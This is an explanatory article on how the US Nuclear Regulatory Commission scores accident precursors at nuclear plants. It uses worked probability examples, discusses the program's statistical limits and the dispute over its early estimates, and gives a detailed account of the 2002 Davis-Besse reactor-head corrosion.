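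None of those four faults was a precursor by itself, and they would have contributed about 1.3×10⁻⁶ even if the relief valve had worked. More than half of the valve's published score is therefore risk from other equipment that happened to fail during the same year. Adding these risks together gives a fair picture of the reactor's condition, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much the loose wire mattered.

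A second analyst and the head of the branch check every potential precursor, and more senior managers check those above the threshold. The licensee then has 30 days to comment. Before 2024 the NRC asked for comments only on events that scored at least 10⁻⁴. A licensee can argue that it had another pump that would have prevented core damage, but the NRC normally wants evidence that it had written procedures for using the pump at the time and had trained operators on them.

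The analyst finished the South Texas case on 29 May 2025, nearly eight months after the failed test. For urgent decisions, the NRC has a separate process that produces a rougher estimate within several days to help decide how closely to inspect. The NRC makes its detailed analyses public and sends precursor analyses to the licensee to learn from. It also publishes annual results, most recently in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

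### How 165 reports became ten precursors

Licensees submitted 165 event reports in 2024. The first reading screened out 141, leaving 24 for analysis. Sixteen of the 24 were not precursors. The other eight produced nine precursors, because a failed diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted once for each of the plant's two reactors.

The licensee filed no report on the tenth precursor, which the NRC learned of through its inspections. In October 2024 a diesel generator at Waterford, a plant in Louisiana, failed during a 24-hour test, and the NRC put the fault's duration at 94 days. Licensees don't usually file a report when a system with several trains loses only one, which may explain the missing report. Compliance with the reporting law can therefore be "virtually absolute," as Sattison says, while some precursors go unreported because the law doesn't cover them.

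Eight of the ten scores came from inspection findings, and seven of those findings were white, which means a risk between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The official result for most of that year's precursors is therefore a range, and two white findings can differ almost tenfold in risk.

### The models and the software

The NRC has a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model for each plant, which contains event trees for the initiating events that could affect the plant. The model also contains fault trees, diagrams that trace the failure of a system, such as emergency power, back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

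SAPHIRE, the NRC's risk-analysis software, finds the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and adds up their probabilities. The analyst runs it once with the plant in its normal state and once with the observed failures. Licensees have access to the model of their own plant, so they can repeat the calculation and challenge it.

SPAR models developed from two sets of simplified event trees that analysts used in the early 1980s, according to an NRC paper on the program. The first versions appeared in 1992, and the agency thinks its earlier, simpler calculations may have overestimated the risk of some events. All SPAR models have covered earthquakes since the end of 2017, and analysts have included high winds in their scores for degraded conditions since 2020. Most models still don't cover fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to estimate those risks separately,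 as they did for South Texas.

### Thresholds

The NRC scores an initiating event by its conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the event, with the failures seen that day, would have led to core damage. For a degraded condition, it uses ΔCDP, the increase in the probability of core damage while the condition lasted. If a reactor shuts down while a barrier is already degraded, analysts calculate both scores and use the higher one.

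| Score | NRC term | Colour of an inspection finding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green | Calvert Cliffs 1, diesel unavailable for 9 days, 2024 (10⁻⁷) |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White | South Texas 1, relief valve, 2024 (3×10⁻⁶) |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow | Sequoyah 1, diesel failure, 2023 (10⁻⁵) |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red | Duane Arnold, loss of outside power, 2020 (8×10⁻⁴) |
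| 10⁻³ and above | Significant precursor | Red | Catawba 2, loss of outside power, 1996 (2×10⁻³) |

The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. It retrospectively scored the 1977 stuck valve at Davis-Besse at 10⁻³, the minimum for a significant precursor. The highest score on its list is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the cables that controlled two reactors.

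The threshold for initiating events is sometimes higher than 10⁻⁶. The analyst runs the plant's model on a standard mishap, in which the reactor permanently loses its normal means of removing heat but all its safety equipment works. If the result is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes the plant's threshold for these events. Unexpected shutdowns are fairly common, and this rule keeps the routine ones out of the count.

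It also excludes some events that were far from routine. On 21 March 2024, a main transformer at Waterford failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, so half of the plant's safety equipment lost outside power and ran on a diesel generator. The feedwater valves then switched to manual control and let in too much water, which cooled the reactor and lowered its pressure enough to trigger the emergency injection signal. The plant's fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire.

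The analyst calculated a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 6×10⁻⁶ for the Waterford fire. This was six times the general threshold but below Waterford's own threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵, so the fire was not a precursor. Four months later, South Texas 1 lost its outside power. The NRC counted that event as a precursor, although its CCDP was lower, at 4×10⁻⁶.

A plant-specific threshold is defensible if the aim is to find events that are unusual for a particular plant, but it works less well for comparing plants. A plant where losing normal heat removal is more dangerous has a higher threshold, so an event there can be riskier than a precursor at another plant and still not count as a precursor.

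### Scoring a loss of outside power

A nuclear plant's safety equipment normally runs on electricity from the grid, with emergency diesel generators as a backup. If both fail, the plant is in a station blackout. Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved diesel generators or, in one case, the ventilation of a generator's room.

Suppose a reactor has two diesel generators and a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam. It loses outside power, and one diesel fails to start. The second diesel works, so nothing worse happens. How close was it to core damage? With invented but plausible probabilities, the path to core damage looks like this:

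| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 1 |
| The first diesel fails | 1 |
| The second diesel fails | 0.05 |
| The steam-driven pump fails | 0.04 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.3 |

The first two steps have a probability of 1 because they happened. Multiplying down the column gives:

CCDP = 1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 6×10⁻⁴

This is about 1 in 1,700, an important precursor. If both diesels had been available when outside power failed, the first one would also have had a 0.05 chance of failing, and the score would have been:

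1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 3×10⁻⁵

Losing one diesel therefore made the event twenty times as dangerous.

The second diesel ran, but analysts set its chance of failure at 0.05 in the calculation rather than zero. They treat observed failures as certain, but they give equipment that worked its usual chance of failing, because it might have failed. If they also treated the successes as certain, every event that ended safely would score zero.

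A real event much like this occurred on 10 August 2020, when a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and left it without outside power for about 25 hours. Both diesels started and kept running. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) still gives a score of 8×10⁻⁴. About 35 percent of that (2.8×10⁻⁴) comes from a single sequence in which both diesels fail, two steam-driven cooling systems fail, and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. The rest comes from other routes to core damage, which a one-path example leaves out. Duane Arnold was also more exposed than many plants because it had only two safety diesels and no neighbouring reactor to borrow power from.

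### When one cause can disable both diesels

The figure of 0.05 for the second diesel assumes that the two diesels fail independently. This is often wrong, because they may have the same design, fuel supplier and maintenance crew. In 1971, workers at the Robinson plant in South Carolina moved the oil-pressure switches of both diesels to a wall about 15 feet away. Trapped air and cold, thick oil then gave low pressure readings at the switches, and neither diesel would keep running. At Turkey Point in Florida in 1973, three backup feedwater pumps failed to start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits.

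Risk analysts call these common-cause failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe them as important contributors to risk in nuclear plant models. The simplest way to allow for them is to estimate what share of failures have a cause that would disable both machines. Suppose the share is 10 percent. If the first diesel has failed, there is a 10 percent chance that the same cause has disabled the second, and otherwise the second has its usual 5 percent chance of failing:

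0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, or about 0.15

With this figure the score for the invented event becomes:

CCDP = 1 × 1 × 0.15 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 1.8×10⁻³

The event's estimated risk is now three times as high, which makes it a significant precursor, although what happened that day is the same. The score with both diesels available also triples, to 9×10⁻⁵, so losing one diesel still multiplies the risk by twenty.

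The right figure depends on why the first diesel failed. A figure of 0.05 is reasonable if investigators find a fault that only that machine could have had, but even 0.15 is too low if they find a bad batch of fuel. Until they know the cause, the analyst needs an average from past failures, which is uncertain even with data from the whole industry because simultaneous failures are rare.

At Duane Arnold, the obvious possible shared cause was the debris that filled the plant's cooling water during the storm. It clogged the strainer on the supply to one diesel and was clogging the other diesel's strainer, where the pressure difference was 11 pounds per square inch against a limit of 15. Analysts replaced the model's usual figures with data on environmentally caused failures, in which 12.6 percent of the events in a pair of strainers affect both. They also added the operators' option of routing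 water around a clogged strainer, which the model had left out, and assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the operators would fail to do so.

### Scoring a fault that lasts for weeks

For a degraded condition, the analyst calculates:

ΔCDP = added core damage frequency × duration

The added frequency is the plant's core damage frequency with the fault minus its normal frequency. Take a diesel that is out of action for 94 days, the duration of Waterford's diesel fault, and suppose that its absence adds 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency. (That rate is invented.) The score is:

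ΔCDP = 10⁻⁵ per year × 94/365 years ≈ 2.6×10⁻⁶

The fault is a precursor. At the same rate it would have crossed the threshold after about 37 days, so a plant that tests its diesels every month would probably have found the problem before then. The Calvert Cliffs fault in the table scored only 10⁻⁷ for nine days without a diesel. This implies an added frequency of about 4×10⁻⁶ a year, so that diesel would have had to be out for about three months to reach the threshold.

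How long a fault lasted is often uncertain, because a standby machine can break without anyone noticing. If a diesel passes a test in June and fails one in July, the fault may have started at any time in between. Under the handbook's basic rule, analysts count the period during which they know the fault existed, plus the repair time. If they do not know when the fault started, they can count half the time since the equipment last worked. The choice can change the score by almost a factor of two.

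Multiplying by duration also gives very short faults a score near zero, however serious they are. In May 2024, an operator at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee closed the wrong valve, which disabled one train of a cooling system while the other was out for maintenance. Neither train was available until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later. NRC inspectors used a set of screening questions to rate the mistake green. A calculation would almost certainly have given the same rating, because four minutes is less than a hundred-thousandth of a year. Even if losing both trains had raised the core damage frequency to 10 percent a year, the score would have been below 10⁻⁶.

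That result correctly measures the risk the plant ran in those four minutes. It is less informative about how dangerous the mistake was, since another operator might have taken an hour to notice it. Analysts include the chance that a working diesel could have failed, but they use a fault's actual duration, even if it could have lasted longer.

Overlapping faults need extra care because the models already include an average amount of planned maintenance. The model assumes that a diesel is out for maintenance about 1.5 percent of the time. Suppose one diesel has an undetected fault for three months while the other is out for 15 hours. The model already expects about 32 hours of maintenance in that time, so the analyst adds nothing. If the fault lasts 15 days and the other diesel is out for seven of them, the model has allowed for only about five hours, and the analyst has to calculate those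 seven days separately. (The NRC gives 2.5 hours in its own version of the second example, apparently because it multiplied by seven days instead of 15. The conclusion is the same.)

### What the method needs

All of these calculations need an agreed end state, and for reactors it is core damage, a well-defined physical outcome that everyone who works on reactor risk wants to prevent. Analysts still have to decide when a plant counts as safe. The standard model for Duane Arnold assumed core damage if the plant had no AC power after 72 hours, even if portable equipment was still cooling the reactor. The analysts removed this rule because they thought its basis was unclear, but they listed the change among the main uncertainties in the score.

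The analyst also has to know the barriers, because leaving one out makes the score too high. This would have happened at Duane Arnold if the analysts had not added the diesel-driven fire pump, which could also have supplied the reactor with water. Leaving out a hazard, such as fire at South Texas, makes the score too low.

Finally, the method needs data on how often each barrier fails, and those data are weak for new equipment. American plants keep portable pumps and generators, called FLEX equipment, for long blackouts. Including them cut Duane Arnold's score about tenfold, which moved the storm from a significant precursor to an important one. But nobody had reliable failure rates for them, and the standard model used the rates for permanently installed machines. A review of early industry data suggested that portable generators were three to ten times as likely to fail to start as installed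 ones, and portable pumps at least eight times as likely. The analysts multiplied all the failure rates by three, which looks optimistic, especially for the pumps.

Even with good data, the published uncertainty is large. For the main part of the South Texas valve's score, the 90 percent range ran from 3.6×10⁻⁸ to 1.5×10⁻⁶, a factor of about 40. That range covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the model and doesn't account for the fires the model leaves out.

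## What the nuclear scores show when they are added up

The NRC summarises its precursors in two ways. The occurrence rate is the number of precursors per reactor-year. The precursor index is the total risk from each year's precursors, averaged over the plants. The two can move in opposite directions. If one year has ten precursors of 2×10⁻⁶ each and the next has one of 8×10⁻⁴, the rate falls by 90 percent while the total risk rises fortyfold.

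### The decade to 2024

From 2015 to 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. To look for a trend, the NRC calculates a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a slope at least as steep as the one observed if the true rate were constant. It recognises a trend if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value was 0.6 for the rate of all precursors and 0.7 for the index, so neither showed a trend.

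The NRC ran the same test on eight subgroups and found one trend. Precursors at boiling-water reactors, one of the two American designs, decreased (p = 0.05). This is weak evidence, because nine independent tests (the original test plus these eight) would produce at least one such result by chance about 37 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). The groups overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

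Two losses of outside power account for about 65 percent of the decade's total risk. One was the Duane Arnold windstorm, which scored 8×10⁻⁴. The other scored between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the total for all 74 precursors was between about 1.4×10⁻³ and 2.8×10⁻³, and the windstorm contributed between 30 and 60 percent of it. Credit for portable equipment cut the storm's score about tenfold. Without that credit, the decade's total would have been four to six times higher. Because one assumption about one storm can change the total this much, a trend test on the index is not very informative.

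The count of precursors is less sensitive to single events, and it gives one reason for concern. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the program's three-year record from 1990 to 1992. This isn't a statistically significant trend (p = 0.2), but the NRC drew attention to it.

### What one reactor's record can show

The United States has 95 operating reactors, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Using that number for the whole decade gives:

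74 / (95 × 10) ≈ 0.08 precursors per reactor-year

The expected number of precursors at an average reactor is therefore 0.8 in ten years. If precursors occur independently, the chance that the reactor has none over those ten years is e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent. The table compares this reactor with one that has precursors at twice the average rate.

| Precursors in ten years | Average reactor | Reactor with twice the average rate |
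|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 32% |
| 2 | 14% | 26% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 22% |

A fifth of the reactors with double the average precursor rate would have no precursors in a decade. An inspector who treated two or more precursors in a decade as a warning sign would miss just over half of the reactors with double the average rate and would wrongly suspect 19 percent of those with the average rate.

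A site's record can change abruptly. In 2024 the NRC found three precursors at South Texas, which has two reactors. It had found only one there before, in 1993, when a diesel generator and a steam-driven feedwater pump failed while another diesel was out for maintenance. At the average rate, a pair of reactors has roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of three or more precursors in a given year. Bad luck is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests, because South Texas stands out only for having had such a bad year. If all 95 reactors were in pairs, at that rate one pair or another would have a year like this about once every 35 years.

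The timing is also partly accidental, since the relief valve fault began in 2021 and happened to be discovered in 2024. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) lists South Texas Unit 2 among five reactors that the NRC placed in the second of its five performance categories for 2025. This may not be independent evidence of a problem, because the lower category may result from the white inspection finding at Unit 2 that was one of the three precursors.

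### The dispute over the first estimate

If precursor scores measure risk, their sum should roughly agree with other estimates of how often severe core damage occurs, but the first sum was much higher. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have such an accident every two to six years. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) gave an average of about 0.3 per thousand from the plant risk assessments published by early 1983. Minogue directed the NRC's research office, which had paid for the Oak Ridge work.

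As in the recent decade, a few events dominated the total. Three Mile Island counts as 1, because its core did melt. The NRC's current scores are 0.4 for the Browns Ferry fire and 0.3 for a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. Dividing the sum of 1.7 by about 430 reactor-years gives 4 per thousand, close to the top of the range even without the other 166 precursors. According to the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten or even a hundred times too high.

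The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, published a rebuttal in September 1982, according to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. As Minogue summarises it, INPO thought the estimate was 30 times too high. It argued that the event trees did not represent the plants' real equipment, that some of the chosen failures were irrelevant, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. INPO also allowed for repairs made since the accidents, and added the reactor-years up to 1982 but not the precursors from those years.

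That last step is a mistake, since it lowers the estimated rate no matter how dangerous the extra years were. Allowing for repairs is reasonable in a forecast, but it doesn't show that Oak Ridge was wrong about the 1970s. Dividing the Oak Ridge range by 30 gives 0.06 to 0.15 per thousand reactor-years. If that had been the true rate throughout the 1970s, the chance of at least one core-damage accident by the end of 1979 would have been between 1 in 40 and 1 in 16. INPO's complaint about the event trees is stronger, because Oak Ridge used generic trees and consulted the plants too little.

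After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range only to 1.3 to 3.5 per thousand. Not all of the reviewers were independent of the dispute. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) assessed the report for Science Applications, which employed both Minarick and Kukielka.

In August 1982 an NRC licensing official told the boards considering new plants that the estimate was not an NRC position (Purple, 1982, *Board Notification*). He added that modifications the agency had required since the accidents should remove about 85 percent of the risk. That would leave 0.3 to 0.7 per thousand, much closer to the figures in the risk assessments.

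This adjustment has some merit because the plants had changed. But an analyst who removes the worst events once someone has fixed their causes will always get a reassuring answer, even though the next bad event may have a different cause. Surprising events are also the best evidence that the models were incomplete.

A second study covered 1980 and 1981. Minogue reports that its preliminary estimate was 0.25 per thousand. Precursors were about as frequent per reactor-year as before but less severe. In the first study, 52 of the 169 precursors had scored at least 10⁻³, compared with eight of the 56 in the second. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the report on those two years, also concluded that average risk had fallen, although it could not show that every decrease was statistically significant.

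The accident record since then is a rough test of these estimates. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1980 without another melted core. Even at the lowest revised Oak Ridge figure, 1.3 per thousand reactor-years, we would expect about five accidents in that time, and the chance of none would be about 0.5 percent, so the old rate can't have continued. At 0.3 per thousand the chance of none is about 30 percent, and at INPO's figures it is higher still, so we can't tell from the record which of the lower estimates was right.

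Minogue concluded that the program's best-known result, the core damage frequency, was also its least reliable, because estimates depend more on extrapolation the further they go along an accident sequence. Even the failure rate for backup feedwater was based on only eight events. He had more confidence in the program's ability to pick out the 50 or so most dangerous events from 19,400 reports.

### Counting the same danger twice

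Minogue also listed double counting among the method's unsolved problems. A simple example shows how it arises. Suppose a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years and loses outside power 20 times. Each reactor has one backup generator, which is broken 5 percent of the time. If a reactor has neither source of power, it has a 1 percent chance of core damage. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected number of core-damage accidents is:

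20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01

Now suppose analysts score every event and fault in the same fleet and add up the results:

| What the analysts score | Calculation | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 losses of power in which the backup worked | 19 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| 1 loss of power in which the backup failed | 1 × 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| 50 reactor-years with a broken backup | 50 × (0.02 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01) | 0.0095 |
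| Total | | 0.0290 |

The total is nearly three times the true figure. The losses of power alone add up to about twice the true figure, because analysts treat the one failure as certain but still give each of the 19 successes a 5 percent chance of failure. Scoring the broken backups then counts the same accident again, as the chance of losing power while the generator was out of action.

The NRC has rules against double counting within a single case, such as using only the higher score when a reactor shuts down during a degraded condition. These rules don't remove the excess in the example, which comes from adding separate cases together. However, leaving out everything below the threshold, including the transformer fire at Waterford, lowers the sum.

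The NRC now uses the index to look for trends, and double counting matters less for that purpose as long as the excess is about the same every year. Reading the index as the fleet's accident rate would be a serious error.

### What the models leave out

A precursor score can only include accident sequences that are in the plant's model or that the analyst thinks to add. When the model lacks fires and floods, the NRC estimates them separately, as it did for the South Texas valve. Changes in the models can also distort a trend. Adding earthquakes and high winds partway through the decade raised later scores, so a flat trend from 2015 to 2024 could hide a small improvement. Credit for portable equipment lowers scores and could hide a deterioration.

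Comparisons with the early years are even harder. Simpler calculations may have made some early scores too high. The NRC also thinks the early counts are probably too low, because the screening rules of the 1970s and 1980s usually excluded a failure if a duplicate system still worked. Analysts later found that such failures can score above the threshold.

The precursor scores leave out some dangers because the program measures only the risk of core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, objects that plant risk assessments in general ignore the used fuel in storage pools, which could also cause serious harm. The precursor scores have the same limit. In 2024 NRC inspectors issued a white finding about security at the Millstone plant, and the program excluded it because it did not raise the risk of core damage. That boundary is reasonable for a program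 about reactor cores, but a low index does not show that the whole plant is safe.

The best defence against the criticism that the models are incomplete is that precursors help to correct them. At Rancho Seco in 1978, an instrument power supply failed and the reactor lost its feedwater. Faulty readings indicated that a steam generator still held enough water, so the operators were slow to open the backup supply and the steam generator boiled dry. Minogue thought this was arguably a new class of accident that earlier risk assessments had not covered, and the NRC began research to fill part of the gap. But such corrections come only after an event, and only if somebody notices that the model was wrong.

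### Whether a flat trend shows that oversight works

The NRC argues that the absence of an increasing trend indicates that the plants manage their risks effectively and that its own oversight works. The test is too weak to support much of this. If the true rate of precursors had been 50 percent higher in the second half of the decade than in the first, the expected split of the 74 precursors would be about 30 to 44. A simple comparison of the two halves is statistically significant only if the split is at least as uneven as 28 to 46, so it would miss the increase about 60 percent of the time. It would miss a doubling about one time in six.

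A truly flat rate would not prove the claim either. Inspections might be keeping the risk from growing as plants age, or the risk might have stayed level without them. The national trend can't show which explanation is right, because the NRC left no group of similar reactors uninspected for comparison.

The long-run record is more persuasive. The NRC's list of significant precursors, those scoring at least 10⁻³, has thinned out remarkably:

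| Period | Significant precursors |
|---|---|
| 1969–1979 (excluding Three Mile Island) | 41 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 |
| 2010–2024 | 0 |

The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002. The NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence, a category that includes significant precursors.

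Overestimated early scores could explain part of this decline, but probably not most of it, since the accident record also rules out a continuation of the old rate. It is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to inspectors, to new equipment that the NRC required, or to better maintenance by the companies. The NRC is more careful about this in its description of the program than in its annual report. In the description, it writes that safety appears to have improved significantly because of its own and the companies' initiatives, but that precursor data should "only be one input" to any conclusion about the trend.

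## Davis-Besse: a corroded reactor head and the culture behind it

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list occurred at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose relief valve stuck open in 1977. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. GAO (2004), the congressional audit office, called this the most serious safety issue in the American commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. The NRC scored the event, and investigators also examined the behaviour of people at the plant and the regulator, so the case helps test how much a precursor score reflects an organisation's culture.

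### How the acid got out

At Davis-Besse, the rods that control the nuclear reaction enter the reactor from above, through tubes called nozzles that pass through the lid, or vessel head. The head is carbon steel 6.63 inches thick, with a stainless steel lining. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can slowly crack in reactor water. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction.

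When water escapes through a cracked nozzle, it flashes to steam and leaves the boric acid behind. Dry crystals do little harm, but a wet solution can dissolve carbon steel at about 4 inches a year, according to tests cited in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. At that rate the acid would get through the head in 20 months, and Davis-Besse ran for two years between refuelling shutdowns. A leak too small for a plant's detectors to measure directly can cause this corrosion.

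A French plant had the first known cracked nozzle of this kind in 1991. Two years later, American plant owners told the NRC that cracks would run along a nozzle rather than around it, and that routine inspections would reveal any leak well before it weakened the head. A crack around a nozzle is more dangerous because the pressure inside the reactor can eject the nozzle. The NRC largely agreed with the owners, though it reserved judgement on cracks around a nozzle. Neither the NRC nor the owners checked whether the inspections were good enough to reveal leaks that early.

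### Years of rust

FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, later concluded that the worst nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years. In 1996 its engineers found rust-coloured deposits on the head, but they could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the surface because they had to push a camera through small drain holes at the edge. The plant first considered cutting larger openings in 1990. It cancelled the work in 1992, revived the plan in 1994, and then postponed it at least 11 times.

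In 1998 boric acid from a leaking valve elsewhere in the cooling system dissolved one of the valve's nuts and 93 percent of another. The NRC cited FirstEnergy for a violation, and the company trained staff to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel.

Boric acid also began to coat the air coolers in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Workers cleaned the coolers 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002, and the engineer responsible requested the next cleaning as soon as one was finished. The filters on the leak-detecting radiation monitors normally needed changing once a month, but they began to clog within a week or two, and at times within a day. In 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide on the filters and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak.

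The company moved the monitors' sampling points to places where the filters clogged less often and installed air filters in the building. It also obtained a licence amendment from the NRC that made a shutdown less likely when monitors were out of service.

By the time the plant shut down for refuelling in 2000, about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits had come out of the drain holes. On the inspection video, workers sound astonished as they talk of "mountains" of boron. A crew washed the head with hot water, but somebody removed the equipment after the first day without asking the engineer in charge. The plant reinstalled the head on schedule with deposits still near its centre, and recorded that the job had gone "without deviations". The plant's quality auditors, who had read the paperwork but had not looked at the head or the video, praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning the head.

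### The delayed inspection

In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. In a bulletin, the NRC then asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, every other American plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had found cracks of one kind or the other.

FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, planned for 30 March 2002, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear advocacy group. NRC staff began to prepare an order that would have closed the plant by the end of December. After the company sent more information, the staff accepted a shutdown on 16 February, on condition that the company took interim steps to reduce the risk and then examined every nozzle.

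On 5 March, workers were repairing nozzle 3 when it tipped to one side, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. Beside it they found a cavity that the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* compares to a football. The lining at the bottom of the cavity was 3/16 of an inch thick. It had bulged but held back more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, which it was not designed to do. *Lessons-Learned From Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* classes the event as a near miss and notes that the repair crew found the cavity by chance.

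### The accident and its score

If the lining had torn, the reactor would have lost its cooling water through the hole. Plants have emergency pumps for such an accident. They first inject water from a tank, and when the tank runs low they recirculate the spilled water from a sump in the containment floor. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that every plant's safety analysis already covers the hole that one broken nozzle housing would leave.

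However, the emergency cooling at Davis-Besse also had faults, which the company identified only after the shutdown. In September 2002 the company concluded that loose paint and other debris could block the screen over the sump. In October it found that debris in the recirculated water could damage the high-pressure pumps. The unsuitable paint and the pump flaw both dated from the plant's construction.

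The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) appeared on 31 January 2005, almost three years after the discovery. Analysts scored all three faults together over one year and got a ΔCDP, the added probability of core damage, of 6×10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. About two-thirds of this comes from a single path:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The head breaks during the year and leaves a large hole | 0.026 |
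| Debris blocks the sump | 0.2 |
| The pumps fail to cope with the reduced flow | 0.8 |

0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 4.2×10⁻³

The analysts put the chance of a break during that year, including smaller holes, at about 20 percent. For the cavity that workers actually found, the chance of a burst within a year was about 2×10⁻⁴, a thousand times lower. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that the cavity's exposed lining would have burst at 2,700 to 3,300 pounds per square inch, well above the normal pressure of about 2,150.

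The analysts got 20 percent by treating the size of the cavity as uncertain. They used experts' estimates of how large it might have been a year earlier, simulated many ways it could have grown, and counted how often the head would have broken. This resembles the rule of assigning a diesel generator its usual chance of failing even when it worked. The approach seems justified here, because nobody was controlling the corrosion and the cavity could have grown faster. But it makes the score depend heavily on what experts believed about how acid corrodes steel.

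The three faults were also much more dangerous together than apart:

| Faults scored | ΔCDP over one year |
|---|---|
| Sump debris only | 10⁻⁶ |
| Pump flaw only | 3×10⁻⁶ |
| Corroded head only | 6×10⁻⁴ |
| All three | 6×10⁻³ |

The separate scores add up to only a tenth of the joint score, because a bad sump hardly matters unless the reactor springs a leak, and a leak is much less dangerous if the sump works.

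Some of the difference comes from newer research on sumps rather than from conditions at Davis-Besse. The head-only score uses the old standard assumption that a sump fails once in 20,000 demands. By 2005, research had suggested that sumps at many plants were far less reliable. When the NRC analysts used the newer research but assumed the sump was free of the extra debris, the score with the corroded head and the pump flaw was still 2×10⁻³ to 4×10⁻³.

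The analysts could not calculate a normal uncertainty range because they had no suitable probability distributions for the sump and the head. Instead, they varied their assumptions, and the more realistic cases ran from about 2×10⁻³ to 3×10⁻², all above the threshold for a significant precursor. This range does not account for the possibility that other experts would have given different answers, or that the cavity could have been found later. Without the cracks at Oconee, the plant might have restarted in spring 2002 with the cavity still growing.

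The analysis also puts the 2001 compromise in perspective. Counting only the known danger, a nozzle shooting out, about six more weeks of operation added roughly 6×10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. If the risk from all three faults was spread evenly over the year, six weeks of it came to:

6×10⁻³ × 6/52 ≈ 7×10⁻⁴

This is more than 100 times as high, and the true figure was probably higher because the cavity was growing. The NRC staff were assessing the risk of a different accident from the one the cavity could have caused.

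### What the investigators found

FirstEnergy's first explanation was technical. *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002) attributed the continued leak and corrosion to inadequate inspection of the head. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the inspections were inadequate. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company also conceded that its staff had recognised each of the warning signs but not their "collective significance".

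The NRC task force, which reported in September 2002, found that managers had put production first. One manager said that the schedule had influenced the decision not to finish cleaning the head in 2000. The engineering staff also fell from 218 to 123 between 1991 and 2001, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60 percent after adjusting for inflation. More than half of the engineers responsible for individual plant systems had less than three years' experience in that role.

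The task force also thought people had asked too few questions. Staff attributed the deposits on the head to leaking flanges above it, although they had found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998. A senior manager watched the video of the dirty head in 2000 but took no further part in the cleaning after approving the use of water. In May 2001, less than a year before the cavity was discovered, a plant engineer told an industry workshop about the valve that had lost its nuts. One lesson on his slides was that red-brown deposits meant major corrosion, and the last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!"

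The NRC had missed the same signs. Its senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits in 2000, trusted the company to deal with them, and did not tell his supervisor. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed matters related to the leakage, but nobody at the NRC connected the evidence. The regional office was busy with plants it considered worse, and NRC officials regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer". In 1999, to save effort, the NRC had also abolished the office it had created after Three Mile Island to study operating experience.

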